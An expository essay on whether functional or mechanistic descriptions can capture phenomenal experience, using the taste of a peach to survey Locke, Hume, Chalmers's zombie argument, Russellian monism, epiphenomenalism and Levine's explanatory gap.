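# Can a functional or mechanistic description exhaust what an experience is like?

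## What it would mean to describe the taste of a peach completely

Philosophers call the way a peach tastes to the person eating it the *phenomenal character* of the experience, and they have long argued about whether a scientific description could capture it in full. A complete description of this kind would cover the parts and chemistry of the eater's brain, every signal that passes through it at the first bite, and everything those signals go on to cause. Some philosophers think that even this description would leave out how the peach tastes. Others think it would leave out nothing, and that it seems incomplete only because of the peculiar way people think about their own experiences. The disagreement is part of the mind-body problem, the question of how minds fit into the physical world, and it applies equally to the look of scarlet or the feel of a toothache.

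### What happens to a peach as it ripens

Much of the physical side is well known. Sugars and acids determine how sweet and sour the fruit is. In *Postharvest Flavor Quality Changes and Preservation Strategies for Peach Fruits*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that glucose and fructose make up a larger share of the sugar in immature fruit, that sucrose dominates once the peach is fully ripe, and that malic acid contributes most to its sourness.

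The aroma changes more drastically. Peaches contain over 100 volatile compounds, molecules that evaporate easily and so reach the nose, and about 25 of these produce the characteristic smell. Qin and colleagues report that in yellow peaches, aldehydes with a grassy smell make up 79–92% of the volatiles at an early stage but only 2–12% in ripe fruit. In ripe fruit, esters, which smell fruity, make up 53–60%, and lactones, several of which smell of peach, make up 25–38%.

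*Two ω-3 FADs Are Associated with Peach Fruit Volatile Formation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reports measurements of compounds in the skin of a single peach variety, from its first growth to several days after picking. Two grassy aldehydes fell by 64% and 85%. Two fruity esters had risen about eightfold and tenfold by harvest. The peach-smelling lactones were undetectable until the fruit matured, then built up quickly after picking. So part of what people mean when they say a peach tastes ripe is that it contains a few molecules that were barely present a week earlier.

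The tongue has little to do with those molecules. It detects sweet, salty, sour, bitter and umami (the savoury taste of broth). Chewing and swallowing push the aroma compounds up the back of the throat into the nose, a route physiologists call retronasal. *Multiscale Coupling From Mastication to Retronasal Aroma Perception* cites the classic demonstration that food tastes bland when something blocks airflow through the nose. Specialists therefore use *taste* for the tongue's contribution and *flavour* for the whole, including smell and texture. Almost everyone accepts that smell contributes most to flavour, but its share varies from food to food, and no sound measurement supports the widely quoted figures of 80 or 90%.

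The eater doesn't notice that taste and smell contribute separately. *The Role of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Sensory Factors in Sweetness Perception* describes "oral referral", in which smells detected by the nose seem to come from the mouth, where they fuse with taste into one impression whose parts people find hard to attend to separately. According to *Clinical Implications of Psychophysical Olfactory Testing*, several brain regions also respond more strongly to a taste and a retronasal smell together than separately. Philosophers follow everyday English in calling the combined impression the taste.

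Suppose chemists and physiologists complete their account of tasting a peach, covering every receptor and nerve fibre involved, and give it to a reader who has never eaten a peach or anything like one. This reader could predict how many days after picking people will call the fruit ripe, and which of two peaches they will prefer. Would the reader know what a ripe peach tastes like? Most people's first answer is no, but it is much less clear what that answer means.

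### Function and mechanism

A single quality of experience, such as the look of scarlet, is called a *quale* (plural *qualia*). Some people distrust the word, mostly because it is used in different senses. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Qualia*, Michael Tye takes it for granted that there are qualia in the broad sense, the qualities a person notices when attending to what an experience is like. Daniel Dennett uses the word much more narrowly, for a nonphysical property that nobody can put into words and about which its owner cannot be mistaken. One can deny that anything fits Dennett's definition and still agree that peaches have a taste. The broad sense is the useful one for stating the dispute, because it lets us call the taste of a peach a quale while leaving open whether it is physical.

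A *functional description* identifies a state by what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. The standard example is a mousetrap, since anything that traps or kills mice counts as one, whatever it is made of (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines *functionalism* as the doctrine that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its role in the system, whatever its internal constitution. On a rough functional description, the taste of a peach is a state that ripe peaches cause. It makes the eater take another bite and say "that's a good one", leaves a memory that comes back in winter, and leads the eater to judge that a nectarine tastes similar and a lemon does not.

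A *mechanistic description* sets out a system's parts, how they are organised and what they do. For the taste of a peach, it would cover particular receptor cells, the fibres that run from them, and the order in which particular neurons fire.

Two systems can match in function and differ in mechanism. Tye's example is a pair of computers that can both multiply any two numbers. To multiply 7 by 6, one might add six sevens together. The other might split 6 into 4 and 2, double 7 to get 14, double again to get 28, and add the two results. Both print 42, and their answers will match for any other pair of numbers.

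How much of a system counts as its function depends on how much detail one asks for, as Tye himself points out in discussing the example. A list of the steps each program runs through is a finer functional description, and at that level of detail the two machines no longer match. Even two machines that run the same program step for step could differ at a lower level, if one used silicon chips and the other brass wheels.

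Two people might say and do all the same things about peaches even though their brains are wired differently. If the wiring affected how the fruit tasted to them, a mechanistic description could capture a difference that a coarse functional one would miss. So a philosopher can reject functionalism and remain a *physicalist*, someone who holds that everything is physical or is fully determined by the physical facts. Elsewhere in science, the two kinds of description work together. To explain digestion, a physiologist says what digestion does and then finds the machinery that does it in a given animal. The explanation holds even if other machinery could do the same work. Philosophers disagree about whether the taste of a peach is also a function that some mechanism performs.

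### Three things that "exhaust" could mean

When people ask whether a description could exhaust an experience, they may be asking any of three things:

- Could anyone put the taste into words, so well that a person who had never had it would know it?
- Could anyone explain the taste, or deduce it, from the physical facts alone?
- Is the taste anything over and above those facts, so that a world could contain all of them and lack it?

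Even if nobody can say what the taste of a peach is like, it doesn't follow that nobody can explain it, or that the taste must be something beyond the functions and mechanisms involved. A failure to explain it wouldn't establish that either.

The best-known early examples are about whether words can convey an experience. In *An essay concerning human understanding* (1690), Locke invited anyone who disagreed with him to see whether words could give a person the taste of a pineapple. He argued that a definition explains a word using several others, each standing for a different idea. Someone who knew all the colours but had never seen a rainbow could therefore learn what it is from the shape, size, position and order of its bands. But a simple idea, as Locke understood it, has no parts for those words to stand for. Comparing pineapple to tastes people remember gets them nearer, but they still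 have only the old tastes in mind. Locke also told of a studious blind man who had puzzled over colours with the help of books and friends, and who announced one day that he now understood what scarlet was, and that it was like the sound of a trumpet.

In a passage on light, Locke made a point that goes beyond the meaning of words. Even if light is a stream of tiny globules striking the back of the eye, he wrote, a blind man could understand exactly what globules and striking are and still have no idea of light. In the same way, knowing the shape and motion of a blade gives nobody the idea of the pain it causes. This is close to the question of explanation, but Locke concluded that the cause of a sensation and the sensation itself are "two ideas". The globules are only the external cause, so the passage leaves open what happens in the person who sees, and whether that is physical. People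 can also have two ideas of one thing, as when a schoolchild knows of Cicero and of Tully without realising that they are the same Roman.

Hume used the same fruit half a century later. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that every simple idea is a faint copy of an earlier sensation, so no one can form a just idea of the taste of a pineapple "without having actually tasted it". He then gave a counterexample. A man has seen every colour for thirty years except one shade of blue, and is shown all the other blues in order from deepest to lightest. He will notice a wider jump where the shade is missing, and Hume thought he could probably supply it from his own imagination. Hume judged the case too odd to justify changing his rule, but it deserves more attention because it suggests that knowing similar qualities can sometimes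 stand in for having experienced the quality itself. A person who has eaten plenty of apricots and nectarines may be able to do something similar for the peach, whereas the blind man with his trumpet had no similar qualities to work from.

Both pineapple examples concern how an idea gets into a mind, not what a taste consists of, so one can agree with Locke about words and still hold that tastes are entirely physical. Leibniz came close to saying this in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684). He accepted that no one can explain red to a blind man, and that we can give someone such a notion only by presenting the thing itself or reminding them of a similar past perception. People reliably recognise colours, smells and tastes without being able to list the marks by which they do it. Yet he thought these notions were composite, because they have causes. When we perceive a colour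 or a smell, he held, we really perceive only shapes and motions, which are too many and too small to attend to individually, just as a fine mixture of yellow and blue powder looks green.

So Locke thought that a taste can't be defined because it is simple, and Leibniz thought it was because the taste is too complicated for us to take apart. The peach gives Leibniz some support, since we taste its sugars, acids and couple of dozen aroma compounds as one impression, but a complicated cause could still have a simple effect. His remark about reminding also shows how much the failure of words depends on the hearer, since the word "peach" conveys the taste well enough to anyone who has eaten one.

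Whether the taste of a peach can be explained in physical terms is a separate question from whether it is physical. In 1925 the English philosopher C. D. Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who knew the microscopic structure of atoms and could calculate anything, but still could not deduce the smell of ammonia. *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers 2002) uses the case to distinguish an *epistemic gap*, which concerns what anyone could deduce, conceive or explain, from an *ontological gap*, which concerns what exists. Chalmers notes that Broad never considered that the first gap might exist without the second, as many physicalists now believe it does. They usually compare the case to water. People had the concept of water long before the concept of H2O, and only empirical work showed that both refer to the same substance. The taste of a peach might likewise be a brain state,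 even though nobody could have worked this out by thinking about tastes and brains. There would then be a real failure of explanation, which the philosopher Joseph Levine named the *explanatory gap*, but no ontological gap.

Chalmers doubts the comparison, because the archangel could deduce from physics that water is H2O but apparently could not do the same for the smell. This is a serious objection, but it is a further argument, and one is needed to get from the claim that nobody could deduce the taste to the claim that the taste is something extra. Someone who decides that the taste is something extra has to give up deducing it from the physical facts alone, but can still try to explain it. Chalmers hopes for basic principles that connect physical processes with experiences, much as physics has basic laws.

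A "yes" would establish more than a "no". If a perfect reasoner could deduce the taste of a peach from the physical facts, then those facts would determine the taste, and the reasoner could learn what a peach tastes like from a long enough book of physics, even if other readers learned little from it.

Most philosophical positions on the taste of a peach fall into four families. Some philosophers hold that the taste is real but that no physical or functional description includes it, so there is more in the world than such descriptions cover. Others accept that nobody can deduce or fully explain the taste from the physical facts, but hold that it is still a physical or functional state. A more deflationary view is that once someone has explained everything a taster can notice, prefer, remember and report, there is no taste left to explain. Structuralists hold that the character of an experience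 lies in its structure, either its similarities to and differences from other experiences or its own internal organisation.

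## The view that description leaves out something real

The best-known argument that the taste of a peach is something over and above the physical facts comes from the philosopher David Chalmers. He expects neuroscientists to explain how a person tells a peach from a nectarine, attends to its sweetness, remembers it and talks about it. Chalmers calls these the "easy problems" of consciousness, because we can solve each one by finding the mechanism that does a particular job in the brain. The "hard problem" is why doing these jobs comes with any experience at all. He thinks someone could know how the brain does every one of them and still not know the answer.

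### From structure to more structure

Chalmers supports this with an argument that has three premises:

- A physical account describes only structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes.
- Whatever a reasoner could deduce from such an account would just be more structure and more dynamics.
- Truths about what an experience is like are not truths about structure and dynamics.

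If all three are right, nobody could deduce the taste of a peach from a physical account, however long the account was.

The claim about physical accounts applies to electrons themselves as well as to their arrangements. An electron's mass is a number that fixes how strongly it resists being accelerated, and its charge is a matter of how it pushes and pulls on other charged things. The same is true of the peach's chemistry. When a fragrant molecule from the peach binds to a receptor in the nose, it starts a chain of reactions that ends in a nerve impulse, and each step is a matter of where things are and how they move one another. Chalmers thinks this will hold for future theories too. Relativity and quantum mechanics brought in new structures and new rules of change, but physicists introduce a new property only to explain phenomena they have already described in terms of structure and change.

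A perfect reasoner could deduce surprising things from a description of particles, including the whole of chemistry, the softening of the fruit and the eater's second bite, but these are all patterns in space and time. Chalmers says that a deduction needs a "conceptual hook", and gives life as an example of something that has one. To be alive is to grow, reproduce and so on, so an account of what an organism's particles do already settles whether it is alive. He finds no such hook for a taste. It doesn't help, he argues, to say that the taste *represents* the sugar in the fruit and then explain representation physically, because "represents" changes meaning between the two steps. Physics can explain how a brain state responds to sugar and guides behaviour accordingly, but a taste doesn't follow from representation in that sense. It would follow if representing sugar meant having an experience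 as of something sweet, but physics hasn't explained that kind of representation.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that experience is more than structure. Tastes do have some structure, since a peach tastes both sweet and sour, and more like a nectarine than a lemon. Chalmers accepts this, but he holds that such likenesses are between specific felt qualities, and that any abstract pattern of distances could exist without experience. He supports this with thought experiments, such as one about a scientist who knows all the physics of colour but has never seen red. Anyone who thinks that a quality is just its place among other qualities will want further argument.

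Other critics challenge the premise about physics. A ball's roundness seems intrinsic to it, yet physicists describe shapes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* describes a repair by the philosopher Derk Pereboom. The ball is round because of the spatial relations among its parts, so its roundness is intrinsic only in a relative sense, and the premise should say that physicists describe no property that is intrinsic in an absolute sense. Philosophers still dispute whether this works. Daniel Stoljar distinguishes several versions of the argument and contends that none succeeds. Alter and Pereboom also find the premise problematic, but they argue that the argument can be restated without it.

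If some version does succeed, it shows only that the taste doesn't follow from a description of the brain. Le (2017, since revised to take in work from 2025), in *The Quantification Horizon Theory of Consciousness*, distinguishes *determining* an experience from *characterising* it. A brain's physical state might determine exactly which quality the person experiences, even though no description of that state could convey the quality. Le imagines a scientist who has never tasted an apple and who follows every physical change in someone biting into one. The scientist still doesn't know the taste, and "the remedy would be a slice, not a further measurement." Le agrees with the possible objection that descriptions never are what they describe, and that a description of a fire doesn't burn, but points out that we can say exactly how hot a fire is without conveying any sensation, whereas how a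 pain feels is the very thing we set out to describe.

Le builds a bold theory on this distinction. Three dice can be numbered so that the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. A device that had to rate the dice by strength would need numbers that can't exist. Le conjectures that a system has an experience exactly when it needs a quantity that can't exist in the same way, and that a complete mathematical model of the brain would break down at those points. The idea is ingenious, but Le admits that it has a large gap, because nothing yet shows why a brain looking at a plain blue wall should run into any such circle.

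The distinction doesn't depend on the dice, and physicalists can accept it too. A brain state could determine a taste by being that taste. To show that the taste is something extra, one has to show that the brain state could have occurred without it.

### Zombies

A *zombie*, in philosophy, is a creature physically identical to a conscious person, atom for atom, that has no experiences. It bites into a peach, its nose and brain respond exactly as a person's would, it says "that's a good one" and reaches for another, and it tastes nothing. Hardly anyone believes that zombies exist. Chalmers argues from the idea of them:

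1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If they are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If they are possible, consciousness is something nonphysical.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke framed the last step by asking whether God, after creating everything physical, had more work to do to make people conscious. If zombies are possible, then he did. The argument would also work with a partial zombie, a creature like us except that peaches taste of nothing to it.

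"Conceivable" must have a fairly strict meaning here. A person can understand circles and ratios without seeing that pi can't be a ratio of whole numbers, and it would be a mistake to conclude that pi might have been one. So the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* adopts a common definition on which something is conceivable if reasoning alone could not rule it out. Chalmers says he can find no contradiction in the description of a zombie, but he allows that this proves little. To strengthen the case, he borrows an example in which tiny people replace someone's neurons, each sending and receiving one neuron's signals by phone. It seems an open question whether the resulting system would feel anything, and he asks why the question should be any less open when neurons do the same work.

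Daniel Dennett thought that people who claim to conceive of zombies underestimate how much they would have to imagine, and end up imagining something that doesn't fit their own definition. The philosopher Robert Kirk, who argued in 1974 that zombies were possible, later came to think that the idea contains a contradiction. On the other side, *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) calls it logically consistent, given present understanding of physics and consciousness, to imagine a universe with the same material history and no experience in it. But the zombie argument requires that zombies remain conceivable under ideal reasoning, not just given what we understand now.

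Many physicalists grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible, and they again use water as an analogy. People could once coherently suppose that the clear liquid in lakes was some compound other than H2O. But Kripke persuaded most philosophers that since water is H2O, it couldn't have been anything else. Zombies may likewise be conceivable but impossible.

Chalmers answers that people who imagined XYZ in the lakes were conceiving of something possible but describing it wrongly. A world could have XYZ in its lakes, but given how we use the word "water", it would contain no water, just a liquid that looks and behaves the same. He thinks that whenever reasoning can't rule something out, some possible world matches what we conceived, though we may have mislabelled it.

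In the case of the zombie eating a peach, it is hard to see how we could have mislabelled the missing taste. A liquid can seem like water without being water, but anything that seems to the eater exactly like the taste of a peach is that taste. We might instead have mislabelled the physical half of the scene. The imagined world might share all the structure of ours, with every particle moving as it does here, and still differ in whatever has that structure. The taste in our world would then depend on some hidden nature of matter, a view philosophers call Russellian monism. The conclusion is therefore that either physicalism as most people understand it is false or Russellian monism is true.

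A physicalist who wants neither must treat the link between brains and experiences as an exception, a necessary connection that nobody could deduce even from the complete physical truth. Chalmers sees no independent reason to believe in such connections and suspects that people postulate them to save their theory. Some physicalists try to explain the exception by appealing to the special concepts people use to think about their own experiences.

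Keith Frankish and others have a simpler objection, which requires no exception. They describe *anti-zombies*, duplicates of us whose purely physical make-up is enough to make them conscious. These seem conceivable too. If whatever is conceivable is possible, then zombies and anti-zombies are both possible. But they have the same physical make-up, and it can't both be enough for consciousness and not be enough. Chalmers denies that anti-zombies are conceivable. It isn't obvious what entitles him to do so, since each side can picture the creature it needs and neither can show that ideal reasoning would never find a contradiction in it. The debate seems to me to be at a stalemate, with people's judgments about the thought experiment reflecting what they already believed.

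### Two places to put the taste

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) states physicalism in its usual precise form, that no mental difference is possible without a physical one. "Possible" here covers every way a world could have been, including worlds with other laws of nature. *Property dualists* deny this. They hold that a brain has both physical and experiential properties, and that only laws of nature connect the two. They need not believe in souls. On their view, when someone bites into a peach, their brain enters a certain state, and a law as basic as any in physics pairs that state with the taste of the peach. A zombie world has the same physical laws but lacks the pairing law.

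DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, recount Chalmers's precedent for treating experience as fundamental. Nineteenth-century physicists such as James Clerk Maxwell found that Newton's account of what exists was incomplete, and added electromagnetic fields to it. The comparison makes the dualist's case look stronger than it is. Electromagnetic fields move compass needles, and physicists accepted them because they explained things that anyone could measure. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) asks how anyone would state, test or confirm a law linking physical states to felt ones, and from whose perspective. Experimenters can match brain states with what people report, but this doesn't favour dualism, because a physicalist who says that a taste is a brain state predicts the same matches.

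*Russellian monism* is named after Bertrand Russell, who argued in the 1920s that physics describes how matter behaves and leaves open what it is. Today's Russellian monists add that something must underlie the behaviour. An electron, for example, must have some property beyond its repelling of other electrons that explains why it repels them. They call these underlying properties *quiddities* and propose that consciousness consists of them, at least in part. On this view, a physiologist who describes the neurons firing as someone eats a peach describes the process only by its relations, and the taste belongs to what the process is in itself. Russellian monists therefore place the taste within the brain activity, whereas property dualists treat it as something additional that is connected to the activity by a law.

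Some Russellian monists are panpsychists, who hold that quiddities are themselves very simple experiences, probably nothing like a taste. Others say that quiddities can make up experiences when suitably arranged but are not experiences themselves, so there is nothing it is like to be an electron. Both groups can reply to the zombie argument that people who think they are imagining an exact physical duplicate have copied the structure and left out the quiddities.

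Panpsychists have to explain how countless particle-sized qualities could add up to one taste. Chalmers considers this *combination problem* easily the most serious difficulty for the view. He would expect the result to be a "jagged collection of phenomenal spikes" rather than the unified experience people have. One reply, drawn from Leibniz, is that we can perceive a mixture without perceiving its ingredients. A taste may seem simple even though it is a blend of sweet, sour and the other basic tastes, so perhaps all experiences have parts that their owners can't detect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this shows only that looking inward can't rule such parts out, and doesn't explain how they would combine. The example is also easier than the panpsychist's problem, because the sweetness and the sourness already belong to the same person. A panpsychist has to explain how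 many tiny subjects could form one, and William James pointed out in 1890 that any group of subjects could apparently exist without forming a further subject.

Some recent work draws on quantum mechanics. When particles become entangled, physicists can describe the state of the whole but can't break it down into a separate state for each particle. *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (2025) holds that new properties and causal powers emerge in entangled systems and solve the combination problem, and *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) extends the idea to persons and their identity over time. Entangled wholes are more than a list of their parts, but physicists describe entanglement by its mathematical structure. By the Russellian's own argument, nobody can infer from that structure that a system has a single point of view,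 let alone that it experiences the taste of peach.

DeBrota and List doubt that adding properties to the world is the right response. Their example is a beige computer screen that Christian List was looking at while writing. "Christian is seeing a beige screen" is true for everybody, while "I am seeing a beige screen" is true only from his perspective, and they suggest that an objective description omits first-personal facts of this kind. A dualist who adds tastes to the description still describes the world from no one's point of view, and says only that somebody, somewhere, has the taste of a peach. Accepting irreducibly first-personal facts calls into question assumptions that scientists rarely state, such as that there is a single objective world. Such facts also seem better suited to explaining why a taste is *mine* than why ripe peaches taste the way they do.

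### Why people's words fit what they taste

A person bites into a peach and says that it is sweet. In principle, physiologists could trace the signals from the mouth and nose through the brain to the muscles that produce the words, and most scientists expect no break in the chain. If that is right, the physical world is *causally closed*, meaning that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. A zombie would say the same words for the same physical reasons. So if the taste is something beyond the physical facts, it's hard to see how it helped cause the person's words.

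Williams (2025), in *Structure & Quality*, illustrates the options with Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. In one version, Williams makes cells redder where they are more crowded. Removing the colour would not change how the pattern unfolds. In another version, red cells and blue cells follow different rules, so nobody can work out the next step without knowing the colours.

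*Epiphenomenalism* is the kind of dualism on which brain states cause experiences and experiences cause nothing physical. Chalmers considers it coherent, if inelegant. People would believe that tastes caused their words whether or not they did, because the words regularly follow the tastes. Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, lays out the objection that people could not then know what they experience. The paper's example is an itch, but the taste of a peach works equally well. The eater's zombie twin has the same brain processes but no experiences, and it too says "peaches taste like this". The twin's belief is false and unjustified. On this reasoning, the eater's belief must also be unjustified because it arose by the same mechanism, which is absurd.

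The standard reply is that the twins don't share a belief. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, Chalmers (2003) distinguishes between thinking of a quality as whatever red things or peaches cause in people and thinking of it directly, by how it feels. On the view that Chalmers and Yetter-Chappell favour, the direct thought contains the experience itself, so a zombie, which has no experience, can't have the same thought. Yetter-Chappell compares the direct thought to humming a tune to ask what it's called.

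Kirk has a good answer to this. He imagines that the brain also gave off minute electrical currents that mirrored its activity and affected nothing. Nobody would know about them, so he asks why we would know about tastes that also affect nothing. Yetter-Chappell responds that the currents are no part of the person, whereas experiences are at least part of what a person is, so a dualist about tastes should also be a dualist about the taster. That may secure the eater's private knowledge of the taste, but it doesn't explain why the spoken sentence came out true, since the brain produced it without any help from the taste.

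Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, argues that epiphenomenalism leaves the fit between experience and behaviour unexplained. Eating an orange puts the brain into a state that makes people eat more, and eating rotten flesh puts it into one that makes them stop. If separate laws pair brain states with tastes, they could have paired these two the other way round. People would then keep eating oranges that tasted to them of rotting meat, and call them delicious. In fact people eat more of what tastes pleasant to them and recoil from what tastes foul, and the epiphenomenalist can't explain why. Chalmers himself grants that the fit between reports and experiences looks like "something of a lucky coincidence". Natural selection can't account for it, because it favours animals for what they do, and animals with the tastes swapped would behave the same way. Schmid, in *The Problem of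 Psychonomic Harmony*, asks the more basic question of why the laws should match the states that the universe actually contains, so that there are any experiences at all.

Pautz traces the puzzle to three assumptions: experiences are distinct from physical and functional states, they are by nature reasons for acting and believing, and the physical world is causally closed. Dualists who give up closure are called *interactionists*, and they hold that the foul taste itself makes people stop eating. Their view requires gaps in physics where experiences can have effects. Chalmers thinks quantum mechanics may provide some, since on one reading of it conscious observation makes a spread-out quantum state settle into a definite one. The idea is respectable, but there is no evidence for it so far. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* sides with interactionism because consciousness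 seems too well adapted to have no effects, an argument that goes back to James. The paper also concedes that existing physics describes living creatures very well, so any new effect would have to be very subtle, and its author admits to struggling even to sketch a satisfactory model.

Russellian monists hope to keep physics as it is and still allow the taste to have effects. If quiddities underlie every physical power, then the qualities that make up the taste do the causing that physiologists describe from outside. Robert Howell objects that these qualities would be "just along for the causal ride". If a different quiddity could have underlain negative charge, electrons would have behaved the same way, so it makes no difference which one they have. Defenders answer that causes don't generally have their effects in every possible world, and that nobody requires this of causes elsewhere.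 Some also deny that the quiddities could have been swapped. That answers Howell, but Pautz presses the point about luck against this view too. The processes behind our reports could conceivably have rested on quiddities that don't add up to any experience, in which case we would all have been zombies who still reported having experiences.

Idealism, the view that consciousness is fundamental and matter depends on it, removes the coincidence more drastically. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that the brain is how consciousness looks from the outside, so a human zombie would be an appearance with nothing behind it. Chalmers objects that views of this kind leave the regularities of the physical world without any simpler explanation.

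Physicalists can avoid Pautz's puzzle by denying that the taste and the brain state are distinct. If they are the same thing, there is no match between two things to explain. Pautz thinks this raises another problem, since it is hard to see how a pattern of firing neurons could be bad in its own right. The taste of rotten meat would have to be bad because people want it to stop, whereas most people would say they want it to stop because it tastes bad.

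## The view that only our explanation falls short

If the taste of a peach is a brain state, nobody has to explain why the two always occur together, but we might still be unable to understand why that state tastes of peach. Levine (1983) argued in *Materialism and Qualia* that physicalism, which he called materialism, may well be true and still leave us unable to see why an experience feels the way it does. This is called the explanatory gap. Physicalists disagree about whether to close it, explain it away or accept it.

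### From Kripke's argument to Levine's

Levine began with an argument of Saul Kripke's against identifying experiences with brain states. It compares two claims:

- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibres.

C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry some pain signals, but philosophers usually use "C-fibre firing" to mean whatever process neuroscientists eventually find to underlie pain. Kripke held that if heat is the motion of molecules, it could not have been anything else. He held the same about water and H2O, and about pain and C-fibre firing. Yet we can apparently imagine heat without moving molecules, and pain without C-fibres, so both claims look as though they could have been false.

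For heat, Kripke could explain this impression away. We imagine something other than molecular motion making us feel warm and pushing mercury up a thermometer, and we mistakenly call it heat. We can't make the same mistake about pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain. So Kripke concluded that pain really could occur without the firing of C-fibres, and that the two are therefore different.

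Functionalists thought they could avoid this argument, since they identify pain with a role that something other than C-fibres could play. Levine replied that roles face the same difficulty. The philosopher Ned Block had asked readers to imagine that the nation of China satisfied a complete functional description of pain. It seems possible that the nation would feel no pain, so the claim that pain is a functional state also seems like it could have been false.

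Levine agreed with Kripke about what we can imagine but not about what follows from it. In his later paper *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Levine sided with those who deny that everything conceivable is possible. But we ought to ask why we can so easily imagine pain without C-fibres, when the corresponding thought about heat stops making sense once we describe it properly.

### Why heat leaves no question open

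Before anyone knew about molecules, people thought of heat as whatever warms the skin, expands mercury and makes some gases rise. Physicists then showed how moving molecules do these things. Levine held that this explanation of heat is complete, because our notion of heat included only what heat does.

Levine later gave a more detailed example, the boiling of water. Some of the molecules near the surface of a liquid move fast enough to escape the attraction of their neighbours. As the water warms, more of them can escape, and the vapour pressure rises. When it equals atmospheric pressure, large bubbles form in the liquid and burst at the surface. Someone who understands this in enough detail, and holds the rest of chemistry fixed, can't conceive of H2O failing to boil at 212°F at sea level, though they can still conceive of some other substance behaving as water does. With pain and the firing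 of C-fibres, each seems conceivable without the other.

Neuroscientists can explain how a sharp object excites nerve endings, how these excite C-fibres, and how the C-fibres trigger the movements that pull the hand away. Levine accepted that this explains an important part of pain. But people also think of pain as feeling a certain way. He could find nothing about the firing of C-fibres that suited it to this feeling more than to any other, so if pain is the firing of C-fibres, the way it feels is "merely a brute fact".

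One might object that the motion of molecules doesn't explain the feeling of warmth. Levine agreed, but said that this was the same problem, because the feeling of warmth is itself an experience. The account of heat looks complete only because physicists leave that experience for others to explain.

The same question arises about ripe and unripe peaches. A ripe peach causes one pattern of brain activity, *R*, and an unripe peach causes another, *U*. Physiologists might trace each pattern to the chemistry of the fruit and explain how the eater tells the peaches apart. Levine's question is why R goes with *this* taste and U with *that* one, rather than the reverse. The chemistry explains why the patterns differ, but the tastes would differ just as much if they were swapped.

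Some things may have no explanation. Levine considered the gravitational constant, whose value, as he understood it, doesn't follow from any basic law. Nobody thinks the theory of falling bodies leaves something out because of this. He admitted that he had no general theory of when a demand for explanation is reasonable. But the constant is a basic feature of the universe, whereas experiences seem to occur only in highly organised things such as brains. Physicalists expect to be able to understand what happens in such things from what their parts do. An unexplained link between brains and tastes is therefore an embarrassment for physicalists, although dualists can accept it as a basic law.

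Levine also imagined aliens who behave in every way as if they felt pain, but whose nervous systems are hydraulic and work by opening valves. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, in which case the aliens don't feel it. Or it might be a broader kind of state that includes both the firing of our fibres and the opening of their valves. Every observation of human beings fits both hypotheses. If we knew which features of C-fibre firing made it hurt, we could check whether the valves had them too. He argued that without this knowledge we could never find out which hypothesis was true, even if one of them was.

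### Is the pairing arbitrary?

The swap between R and U may be harder to imagine than it looks. Farkas, in *Closing (or at Least Narrowing) the Explanatory Gap*, separates three questions about any experience:

- Why does this brain process go with this quality and not a quite different one?
- Why does it not go with a slightly different quality?
- Why does it go with any quality at all?

Farkas thinks Levine was asking about quite different qualities, and that we can answer him if we stop looking for a direct fit between fibres and feelings. C-fibres perform a certain role, and the feeling fits that role. Pain is unpleasant, so people try to stop it. It also has a felt location, which directs them to the injury, and it usually gets worse as the damage does. The smell of petrol could not easily play this role. Smells have no felt place in the body, and someone who hurt a knee and a hand in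 a fall would have to pick out, say, onion and burnt toast from one confusing mixture.

This works for the peach up to a point. The pleasant sweetness of the ripe fruit suits a state that makes people take another bite, and the sour, grassy taste of the unripe one suits a state that makes them stop. Pautz used the same kind of fit against dualists, who have to treat it as luck. But saying that people eat more *because* the peach tastes good uses the taste to explain the behaviour, whereas Levine wanted to start with the neurons and explain the taste. Farkas favours a view on which experiences have their roles because of how they feel, and says that this view is neutral about whether physicalism is true. The fit also doesn't explain why a ripe peach tastes of peach rather than of something else equally sweet and pleasant. Farkas is unsure whether anyone can explain such finer differences,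 and doesn't claim to have explained why there are any experiences.

### Two ways of thinking about one state

Many physicalists who accept the gap attribute it to our concepts. A *phenomenal concept* is one we use to think of an experience in terms of how it feels, as when someone bites into a peach and thinks "that taste again". A neuroscientist who thinks about pattern R uses a quite different concept, but both people may be thinking about the same state. Byrne writes in *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent* that accepting such special concepts has been fairly orthodox among physicalists since the 1990s.

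Levine discusses an objection to this view. People can think of the Morning Star and the Evening Star without realising that both are Venus, because Venus has two properties, appearing in one place in the morning and another in the evening. According to the objection, the taste and the brain pattern must work the same way. If we know one state through two properties, and one of these is its taste, then the taste seems to be a property distinct from everything the neuroscientist describes. Physicalists therefore need an account of phenomenal concepts that doesn't introduce this extra property.

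The philosopher Brian Loar proposed in 1990 that phenomenal concepts are *recognitional*. A person can learn to recognise a kind of cactus on sight, as "one of those", without knowing its name or anything else about it, while a botanist may have a theoretical concept of the same cactus. The person recognises the cactus by a further property, the way it looks. But Loar suggested that we recognise a taste by the taste itself, without relying on any further property.

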